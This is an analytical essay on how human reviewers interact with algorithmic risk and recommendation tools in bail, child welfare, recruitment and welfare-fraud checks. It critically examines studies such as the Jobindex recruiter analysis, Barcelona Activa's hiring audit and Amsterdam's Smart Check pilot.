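Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, solve this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a court date or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. The algorithm would have released the 70 people with the lowest scores. If 11 of those would have got into trouble, its rate is 15.7%. The measure of the judge's overrides is:

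Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Here, Δ is 4.3 points, so her overrides made the decisions less accurate. If she had followed the algorithm's risk ranking and overruled recommendations only to release more or fewer people, Δ would be zero.

But some of those 70 low-scoring people were in jail, where they could neither miss court nor commit a new crime outside. Because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues can estimate how those people would have behaved if released. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, strict judges release 60%, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. For judges who release 80%, the misconduct rate is 16%, and for the most lenient, who release 95%, it is 17.5%. Extending that trend gives a rate of about 18% if a judge released everybody.

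They applied this method to a large mid-Atlantic city that used a risk tool from 2016 to early 2020. Judges saw a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

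The skilled judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information the tool did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges also more often attached conditions such as counselling or treatment, and less often demanded money.

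The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They were also more easily swayed by events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct. This looks much like the fear of blame that Albright describes.

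An arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. If police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who discounts Black defendants' scores for that reason could appear less accurate when she is being fairer. Angelova and colleagues reduce this worry by showing that their results are similar when they count only missed court dates, and similar for defendants of different races. But Δ measures accuracy, and a judge could be more accurate than the algorithm overall while most of her mistakes harm one group.

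The method also requires a single, measurable aim. Bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Virginia's sentencing judges have several aims, so a low accuracy score would not prove that they were judging badly. Hiring is more like sentencing in Virginia. An employer trying the method would have to define a successful hire, assign applications to recruiters at random and collect enough results for each recruiter. Few employers could do this for a small team.

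### Overrides that leave no record

These studies compare a recorded score with a judge's decision, but people also influence the score itself. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work on pretrial cases, including pretrial officers and public defenders, and visited eight jurisdictions. She did most of her research in Virginia, which by then used a risk tool for bail as well as the one for sentencing. She counts as an override anything staff do to change the tool's inputs or outputs, recorded or not.

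One question on the Virginia form is whether the defendant has a job. The rules require 20 hours of work a week. One officer told Riley that he did not care whether the person declared the income for tax, because he thought the question was about how people spent their time. Another officer might count only official employment, so two defendants with the same informal job could receive different scores. An auditor with the court's records would see only that one was recorded as employed and the other was not.

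Some defendants never receive a score. The Virginia tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined, to avoid arranging it. A public defender said that courts could hold a missing interview against the client. When pretrial officers openly depart from the tool's recommendation, they must give the court a written reason. Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city can also recommend an override. They did so in about 8% of cases, almost always in favor of detention.

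Riley's interviews cannot show how common any of this is or whether it harms one group more than another, but they do show that a record of judges' overrides is incomplete. A process audit would need to check a sample of the answers behind the scores and count the people who had no score.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Riley notes that overrides in child welfare, unlike many in the courts, may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy. The best-known evidence comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to give the screener a risk score.

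Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of these decisions in a 2022 study. If the tool had decided alone, the county's investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the screeners said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the score left out.

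In a 2020 paper, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a technical fault in the same tool, which for a time displayed some wrong scores because of errors in the underlying data. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is direct evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in ordinary work. However, these errors affected particular cases, and a screener could notice that a score did not fit the family described on the phone. She would have no such clue if the tool rated every Black family slightly too high.

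The reduction from 20 points to 9 also depends on the rule the researchers chose for turning the tool's scores into decisions, since the tool never decided alone. A different rule could produce a different gap. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer if the reports about the two groups differ in seriousness. The study compares the screeners with the tool, so it does not show whether the screeners were fairer with the score than they had been without it.

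In Kentucky, the racial gap grew from 3.3 points under the recommendations alone to 9.3 points after judges made their decisions. In Allegheny County, it shrank from 20 points to 9. The gaps after human decisions were almost the same, but the gaps under the tools alone differed widely. Kentucky's rule recommended leniency for nearly everyone, which left little room for a racial gap, while Allegheny's tool would have produced a wide one. Human review can therefore appear to reduce bias or cause it, depending on the tool.

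### Information, time and incentives

The reviewers who helped had useful information that their tool lacked. Allegheny's screeners knew what the caller had said, while the score came from past records. The skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city paid attention to mental health and money. The professionals in the European hiring experiment had no such information.

Extra information is not enough, because the less skilled judges in the city saw the same reports as their colleagues, and most would have done better to ignore what the reports added. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. That would be more specific than telling reviewers to be careful or warning them about bias in general, but nobody has yet shown that it works on these judges.

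Time probably matters, but the field studies cannot show how much, because none of them gave some reviewers more time than others. Kentucky's judges had a few minutes on the phone and could not question the defendant. But the skilled and unskilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city worked under the same system, so lack of time cannot explain the difference between them.

Incentives do not clearly distinguish the helpful reviewers from the rest. Kentucky elects its judges, and Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint its own, so judges in both states have reason to fear a release that causes public outrage. Allegheny screeners have a similar worry, because dismissing a report may lead to a scandal if the child is later hurt, while an unnecessary investigation mostly harms the family. Fear of blame alone would lead screeners to investigate nearly everyone with a high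 score. They sometimes did not, perhaps because a supervisor who approved the override would share the responsibility. An agency could test this guess by requiring a second signature in some cases and not in others.

Requiring a second signature could also do harm because it makes overriding harder. If the requirement applies only to lenient overrides, it will make decisions harsher. It would be fairer to require the same explanation for harsh and lenient overrides, and to check some decisions that follow the tool's recommendation as well.

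### From checklists to current AI

All these tools predate current AI. Kentucky's officers could add up a score by hand, and Virginia's sentencing tool was a similar list of weighted questions. Employers can now buy software that reads a whole CV and gives reasons for its recommendation in fluent prose.

Newer methods would not necessarily have made the courts' predictions much better, because the records limited how accurate any algorithm using them could be. Angelova and colleagues found that the city's simple scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model for Virginia, and even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

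If the tool could take in new kinds of information, such as the caller's own words, an Allegheny screener would lose part of her advantage and might have less to correct. Its mistakes might also be harder to spot. With a checklist, a judge can see that the score omits a defendant's mental health, but someone reading a fluent summary may not know what the software left out. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the tool is a poor guide to how today's recruiters would compare with today's software, because the comparison depends on the information available to each, which has changed.

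Albright's result should carry over better to hiring, because it does not depend on how the tool makes its predictions. The Kentucky law changed judges' decisions without changing the score. Her explanation may apply less strongly to hiring, since a state legislature had endorsed the recommendation and a vendor's name may not protect a recruiter as well. But employers, like judges, usually see only one kind of mistake. An employer that wants recruiters to challenge biased rejections would have to make it safe for them to be wrong sometimes, for example by judging them on all their overrides in a year rather than on the one that failed.

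## Recruiters, an algorithm and the two combined on a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can use or ignore an algorithm that recommends candidates. This allowed Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, to compare three ways of finding people for a vacancy: the algorithm alone, recruiters alone, and recruiters who started from the algorithm's list and also ran their own searches. Women fared worst with the algorithm alone and best with the combination. The evidence that recruiters improved on the algorithm is fairly good, but the evidence that the combination beats recruiters alone is much weaker.

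### From the vacancy to the contacted candidates

Companies pay Jobindex to find suitable people among more than 180,000 CVs. For each vacancy, a recruiter contacts roughly 15 to 25 candidates and encourages them to apply. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown the recruiter the 100 CVs it scores as the best match for the text of the advertisement. The recruiter can pick suitable people from this list and then search the database for more, using criteria such as job title, education and experience, or skip the list and search from the start. Either way, the recruiter decides whom to contact. The search results hide candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

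Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025, excluding those shared by several recruiters. Recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates for these vacancies, or 23 per vacancy, counting people each time they were contacted. Recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for the other 21,695.

### Equal rates among qualified candidates

The study's measure is conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates for men and women among qualified candidates only:

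P(contacted | woman, qualified) = P(contacted | man, qualified)

Dividing the left side by the right gives a ratio that works like the impact ratio, except that it rises above 1 when women do better than men.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified accountants. A recruiter contacts 8 of the qualified women and 12 of the qualified men. The contact rate is 20% for each qualified group, so the ratio is 1, even though the recruiter contacted more men.

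Kaya and Bogers chose the measure after interviewing 40 recruiters, other Jobindex staff, job seekers and employers for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Most interviewees thought qualifications should come first, and many wanted a shortlist to match the mix of people available. The researchers warned that qualifications can themselves reflect bias, because women may have had fewer chances to gain the experience employers ask for.

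For their main results, however, Kaya and Bogers counted every CV online in a given month as qualified. They acknowledge that this turns conditional parity into ordinary demographic parity, which ignores qualifications. In the accountancy example, that measure would compare eight of 1,000 women with 12 of 1,000 men and give a ratio of 0.67, even though the recruiter treated qualified women and men alike.

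Pooling hid a gap in the earlier example of accountancy and clerical posts, but it can also create one. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reproduces admissions figures for six departments at the University of California, Berkeley. Together, the departments admitted 44% of the men who applied and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.69. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. More of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

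### The ratios at each stage

The table gives average monthly ratios of women's selection rate to men's. If a recruiter contacted n people about a vacancy, the "top recommendations" are the first n names on the algorithm's list for that vacancy, so they show what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted people automatically.

| Candidates | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's full list of 100 | All | 0.642 |
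| Top recommendations | All | 0.699 |
| Top recommendations | List inspected | 0.710 |
| Contacted from the list | List inspected | 0.791 |
| Contacted through searches after seeing the list | List inspected | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted | List inspected | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted | List skipped | 0.813 |

Women own about 48% of the CVs whose owner's sex is known, so a ratio of 1 would mean 11 women among 23 contacted candidates. The algorithm alone would have chosen nine women. Recruiters who skipped the list contacted almost ten, and those who used it contacted just over ten. Recruiters who used the list therefore contacted about one more woman for every three or four vacancies than those who skipped it.

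### Did recruiters correct the algorithm?

The best comparison is between the algorithm's top recommendations and the people recruiters contacted from the same list for the same vacancies. The ratio rises from 0.710 among the recommendations to 0.791 among the people contacted, which removes a little over a quarter of the gap. Choosing from the algorithm's list is human review in the strict sense, and because the vacancies are the same, differences in their mix cannot explain the improvement.

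Part of the rise may still have come from the ranking. The ratios for the two groups of contacted candidates, 0.791 and 0.876, average 0.854 only if roughly a quarter of contacts came from the list, or about six per vacancy. The list treated women better near the top than further down, so the ratio for its first six names might already have been above 0.710. A recruiter who just contacted those six would appear to have corrected some of the bias. Kaya and Bogers could test this by comparing recruiters' choices with the same number of names from the top of the list.

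The claim that people and the algorithm do better together is based on comparing different vacancies. Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed and which industry it was in. If they used the list more for office jobs than for building work, the women's ratio would be higher with the list even if it changed nobody's choices.

The algorithm produced a list for every vacancy, whether or not recruiters looked at it, and its results suggest that the vacancies where they did look would have had a higher ratio anyway. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters inspected the list and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't. For the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives 0.66 and 0.61. So the algorithm's ratio was 0.03 to 0.05 higher for the vacancies where recruiters inspected the list, and the recruiters'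 own ratio was 0.04 higher for those vacancies. The type of vacancy could therefore account for the whole advantage of the combined process.

Kaya and Bogers also emphasise the ratio of 0.876 for searches after seeing the list, and suggest that seeing the recommendations improved those searches. But a recruiter who has already taken the obvious candidates from a list that favours men has fewer obvious men left to find, so her later search will include more women even if she contacts the same people overall as she would have without the list. Only the totals, 0.854 and 0.813, are comparable. The paper's text gives the difference between them as 0.063 and calls it statistically significant, but 0.063 is the difference between 0.876 and 0.813.

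### Within occupations

Jobindex's gap persisted within occupations, whereas Berkeley's largely disappeared within departments. Kaya and Bogers divided vacancies and CVs into 87 job categories and found that recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in 85% of them. The women's ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where women own 64% of the CVs, 0.59 for electricians and 0.49 in iron and metal work. Women did better than men in executive management, at 1.39, and in hairdressing and personal care, at 3.19.

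These figures come closer to conditional parity, but a job category is still a crude measure of who is qualified. Software assigns the CVs to categories, so an office manager at a building firm might count as a construction candidate. If women in that category are more likely than men to do office work, recruiters looking for bricklayers would have good reason to contact fewer of them. The figures also combine vacancies with and without the list, so they cannot show whether using the list helped women within an occupation.

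### Why review might work better here than in a laboratory

Hiding names and photos probably helped, perhaps by keeping Jobindex's recruiters from adding much bias of their own. Monash University's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process* describes an experiment in which 500 technology recruiters scored women lower than men when they knew the applicants' gender, but not when they didn't. Hiding these details cannot explain why Jobindex's recruiters did better with the list than without it, since the search results hid them in both cases.

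Deliberate correction is also unlikely, because a recruiter who does not know which candidates are women can only guess how to balance her selection. In the interview study, the researchers described a list for an IT management job with only men near the top, and none of the ten recruiters reflected on whether they could spot such an imbalance themselves. More likely, the recruiters judged people's suitability differently from the algorithm. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned old preferences from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, the recruiters reduced its bias without knowing about it.

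The recruiters' freedom to search also mattered. Participants in the University of Washington experiment had to choose from five CVs, whereas a Jobindex recruiter who disliked the list could search the rest of the database. Someone who can only accept or reject recommendations cannot contact a woman whom the algorithm left out.

Recruiters also had final responsibility for whom they contacted, and could see how many of those people responded positively. But responsibility to a client can work against fairness. Jobindex staff told interviewers that some customers did not want women who had small children or were of an age to take maternity leave. Recruiters had no reason to avoid women based on the response figures, because vacancies with a higher women's ratio had almost the same rate of positive responses as others.

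Unlike the judges in Kentucky, the recruiters differed little from one another. Which recruiter handled a vacancy explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, possibly because they all used the same search engine. Changing the search engine may therefore do more for women than retraining particular recruiters.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked online participants to shortlist invented candidates whose profiles suggested European or non-European origins. Giving both groups equal visibility in the ranking did not necessarily produce balanced shortlists. The results also depended on the task, including how participants worked through the list.

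Over the 27 months, the women's ratio rose for vacancies where recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the algorithm's own recommendations also rose, although nobody retrained it, so a change in the CVs or the vacancies is at least as plausible an explanation. Recruiters who use generative AI may even lose skills, as those in a study by Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) reported, and the researchers think this loss endangers meaningful oversight. The Jobindex algorithm only ranks CVs, so its results may not apply to a tool that also summarises candidates or explains its choices.

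### What the data leave out

Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer gender from first names for many CVs, and it remained unknown for about 23%. This method was highly accurate when they tested it on people who had stated their gender, and the trends were the same when they used only those people. Still, a company that wants to check for bias would do better to keep asking for gender and store the answers where auditors can see them but recruiters cannot.

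A more serious gap is that Jobindex does not know whom its clients hired. About 15% of the contacted candidates responded positively, 14% negatively, and the rest did not reply. Employers could have favoured men among those who applied, or corrected the imbalance, without affecting any of these ratios.

Kaya, who also works for Jobindex, was the only author with access to the data. That makes the analysis harder for outsiders to check, although a company seeking flattering results would be unlikely to publish a ratio of 0.64 for its own algorithm.

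### What a randomised version would need

As each vacancy reaches a recruiter, Jobindex could decide at random whether she sees the list. The researchers would then compare all the vacancies in each group, including those where a recruiter received the list and ignored it, because leaving those out would let her choice distort the results again. A third group could search first and see the list afterwards, which would show whether the recommendations influence later searches.

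For a sample of the vacancies, people who did not know the candidates' sex would need to judge who was qualified. The researchers would also have to follow candidates through to interviews and job offers, preferably with outside analysts checking the data.

Each group in the trial would need about 1,500 vacancies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.813 and 0.854, if every contacted candidate were an independent observation. But candidates contacted for the same vacancy tend to be similar (most candidates for an electrician's job are men, for example), so the real number could be several times higher. Jobindex handled about 2,200 vacancies a month during the study and could probably finish the trial within a year.

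Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, show that a recruitment platform can run a trial of this kind, though theirs was not mainly about bias. They randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to either ordinary screening or a process that began with an interview conducted by AI. The managers who held the final interviews did not know which process each applicant had been through.

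About three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview did not complete it, and women dropped out slightly more often than men, by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Women's completion rate was still about 0.94 times men's, a figure known as the impact ratio. Differences by age and experience were clearer. Among those who completed the interview, the third who gained most from ranking by AI score instead of CV score were 24 years old on average and had 2.7 years' experience. The third who lost most were 27 and had 5.6 years' experience. Ranking by AI score may correct a bias against beginners or create one against experienced applicants, and the researchers had no data on later job performance to show which.

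## Independent audits of systems in use

The Jobindex figures exist because an employee of the company could analyse its records. Outside auditors rarely get such data, and they have no authority to change a system when they find something wrong. Even so, outsiders have exposed bias in products already on sale, and some companies then changed those products.

### Face analysis and health care

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a person in a photograph is a man or a woman. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

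A developer could easily have missed this. In two existing photo collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a collection, a program that fails on 35% of them and on 1% of everyone else has an overall error rate of only 2.7%.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The three companies in the first audit, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, had all released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. These results suggest public criticism pushed the named companies to act, but there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too.

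In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited the commercial health-care algorithm mentioned earlier, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm used patients' costs as a stand-in for illness. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one sees doctors regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get care and costs $7,000. A tool that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient higher for extra help.

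An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues also had data on patients' health, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate is based on past records and does not count patients who later received more care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the team was working with the tool's developer on the problem.

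### Barcelona's public job service

Those audits tested products, but in August 2026 Galdón-Clavell published an audit of a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency finds candidates for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst on its staff. The analyst turns the job description into filters and keywords, and uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns matching profiles. The analyst reads these and draws up a shortlist, and the employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

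An analyst reviewed every shortlist before an employer saw it, but the analysts had no written criteria, and nobody recorded their keywords or their reasons for leaving candidates out. TalentClue's filters included sex and age, but there is no record of whether analysts used them.

Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. The impact ratio was about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell did find gaps when looking at shortlisting for different kinds of job.

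| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs but worse for other jobs. The vacancies they were matched to had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women were matched to lower-paid vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors, so the mix of sectors does not explain the whole difference.

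Some sectors had much larger gaps. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist, so they reached the shortlist at 0.46 times the men's rate. In health care, women's share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, so men reached the shortlist at 0.78 times the women's rate. Fifteen of the 20 sectors showed no significant change.

The results for smaller groups are less certain. Analysts shortlisted ten of the 285 entries from non-binary candidates (3.51%), compared with the 34 they would have shortlisted at the men's rate. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to an employer, but it forwarded only about 0.5% of entries even for Spanish candidates, and at that rate one or two would have been expected.

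Nobody over 55 appears in the data, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force and might have accounted for about 77,000 entries. Galdón-Clavell lists several possible reasons, including a failure to register older people, exclusion during searches, and a dataset that someone had cut off at 55. The last seems the most likely, because prejudice would probably not have excluded every older person, and candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group.

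### Staff, platform or applicants

Analysts shortlist candidates from the results TalentClue returns, so a drop between matching and shortlisting may reflect their choices, but it may also reflect how TalentClue ranks those results. If an analyst stops reading after 30 profiles, the ranking determines which candidates get read. The data also don't include candidates' skills or experience, so the men in a given sector may have been better or worse qualified for its vacancies.

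Education could explain part of the gap. People with higher education were shortlisted at rates about 40% lower than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for junior posts. Women held most of the higher qualifications. If 600 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men had degrees, and analysts shortlisted 6% of graduates and 10% of everyone else regardless of sex, 76 women and 84 men would be shortlisted, a ratio of 0.90. On these assumptions, education would account for less than half of the gap in mid-salary jobs.

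Although human review was present throughout, the data cannot show whether the analysts created the gaps, passed them on or reduced them. At Jobindex, researchers could compare the algorithm's list with the recruiters' choices for the same vacancy. Barcelona Activa could have made the same comparison possible by saving each set of search results.

The paper also has unresolved problems. It reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's sex, yet it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, leaving at most 17,000 of the 497,000 entries with no sex recorded. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. The salary analysis must therefore omit many entries, and candidates in those entries were shortlisted more often. One person can also appear in many entries, so the significance tests, which treat entries as independent,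 overstate the certainty of the results.

It is also unclear how far candidates chose their own vacancies. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work because analysts matched candidates to vacancies, but one of the paper's charts refers to the salary of the "role applied to".

Galdón-Clavell presents the near-equal hiring figures as what a model audit would have reported. But those figures describe results after staff and employers had made their choices, and nobody tested TalentClue's output separately. They are also incomplete, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions. The audit does show that pooling every kind of job can hide a gap, as it did in the earlier example of accountancy and clerical posts.

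A European Union research project supported the work, so the agency was not simply paying for a favorable report. But the paper recommends continuous monitoring with help from independent evaluators, and Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas.ai, sells audits.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

Amsterdam knew far more about its own system. In 2019, the city began developing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers already did this job, and more than half of the investigations they triggered found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigations can be intrusive, since officials may demand bank statements or visit someone's home unannounced.

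Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, gives results for the first version of the model:

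| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

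That choice can hide a disparity between the groups. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have flagged 26% of those Dutch applicants and 35% of those non-Dutch applicants.

The city then tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

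The city also tested its caseworkers and found the opposite bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations have measured their staff and software against the same standard before choosing between them.

The data scientists reweighted the training examples to correct the model. They gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not examined, grew.

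### The live trial

Smart Check began assessing real applications in the spring or early summer of 2023 (accounts differ) and had processed nearly 1,600 by the end of the summer. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one official checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias.

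In the live trial, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations, and that its flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers' had been. One likely reason for the extra investigations is that over half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. The city could have addressed the increase by raising the cut-off score, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

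The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account from Lighthouse Reports. It describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance deserves more weight because it is based on counts the city supplied, whereas the platform gives no figures.

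The two accounts may both be right about bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. A trial of 1,600 people could easily be too small to show whether the model was biased.

The measure of error was also flawed, because a flag counted as wrong if staff decided that the application did not need investigating. The city admitted that such judgements were subjective. For example, the model might flag 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, with half of each group deserving investigation. If staff clear 50 of the Dutch applicants but only 40 of the others, the model will appear to be biased against Dutch people even though the bias is in the staff's decisions. An audit that treats reviewers'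 decisions as correct will reflect any bias in them.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" show that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it, but Groot Wassink thought it would be very difficult to justify such a biased model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

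Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city had required evidence that the model was fair before continuing to use it, but it did not require this of the caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

### What auditors are allowed to see

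Auditors can test a face-analysis program by buying access and submitting photographs. They cannot do this with a welfare model or a recruitment platform's ranking, because the evidence is in confidential records. TalentClue did not give even Barcelona Activa, the agency that used its platform, the matching rules or the results of any fairness tests. The agency also could not see whom the search had left out.

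Galdón-Clavell recommends that public bodies demand this information before they buy a tool. That seems the best time to ask, because a vendor that wants the contract has a reason to agree. An auditor who asks five years later has nothing to offer in return. Employers with little buying power may need a law to get the same terms.

Journalists have had to fight for access. For an earlier investigation of a European city's welfare algorithm, Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the training data, the model and the code. Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and documents at once, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore designed tests for the city to run on the real data, and received only totals for each group.

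This arrangement protected people's privacy and could work elsewhere, but it depends on trust. The journalists could not rule out invented numbers, though they saw no sign of any. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it reran parts of the analysis.

An audit's recommendation can also change from one run to the next. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran thousands of simulated audits on US census data. Each compared several ways of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the data on race and sex from those methods changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random sample changed it in 54%. Unless auditors publish how much their results vary between runs, readers may blame missing data for changes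 caused by random variation.

Tomar also found that setting different cut-offs for different groups, a common remedy, reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served group. Gaps between groups can therefore shrink simply because the model has become worse for everybody. An auditor who reports a smaller gap should also report each group's results before and after the change.

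### A snapshot of a changing process

In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio (women's rate divided by men's) rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The fall in the overall rate alone would have halved the gap, but women's position relative to men's also improved, for reasons that can't be determined from the data.

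An auditor would have reported a serious problem in 2017 but might have reported none in 2022. The published audit appeared almost four years after its data ended, so it is weak evidence of how the agency treats applicants now. In Amsterdam, a model that had looked fair in testing looked biased on live applications only months later. Hilde Weerts, interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can really identify discrimination only after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception, because it exposed bias before the model affected anyone, but it did not predict the live trial's results.

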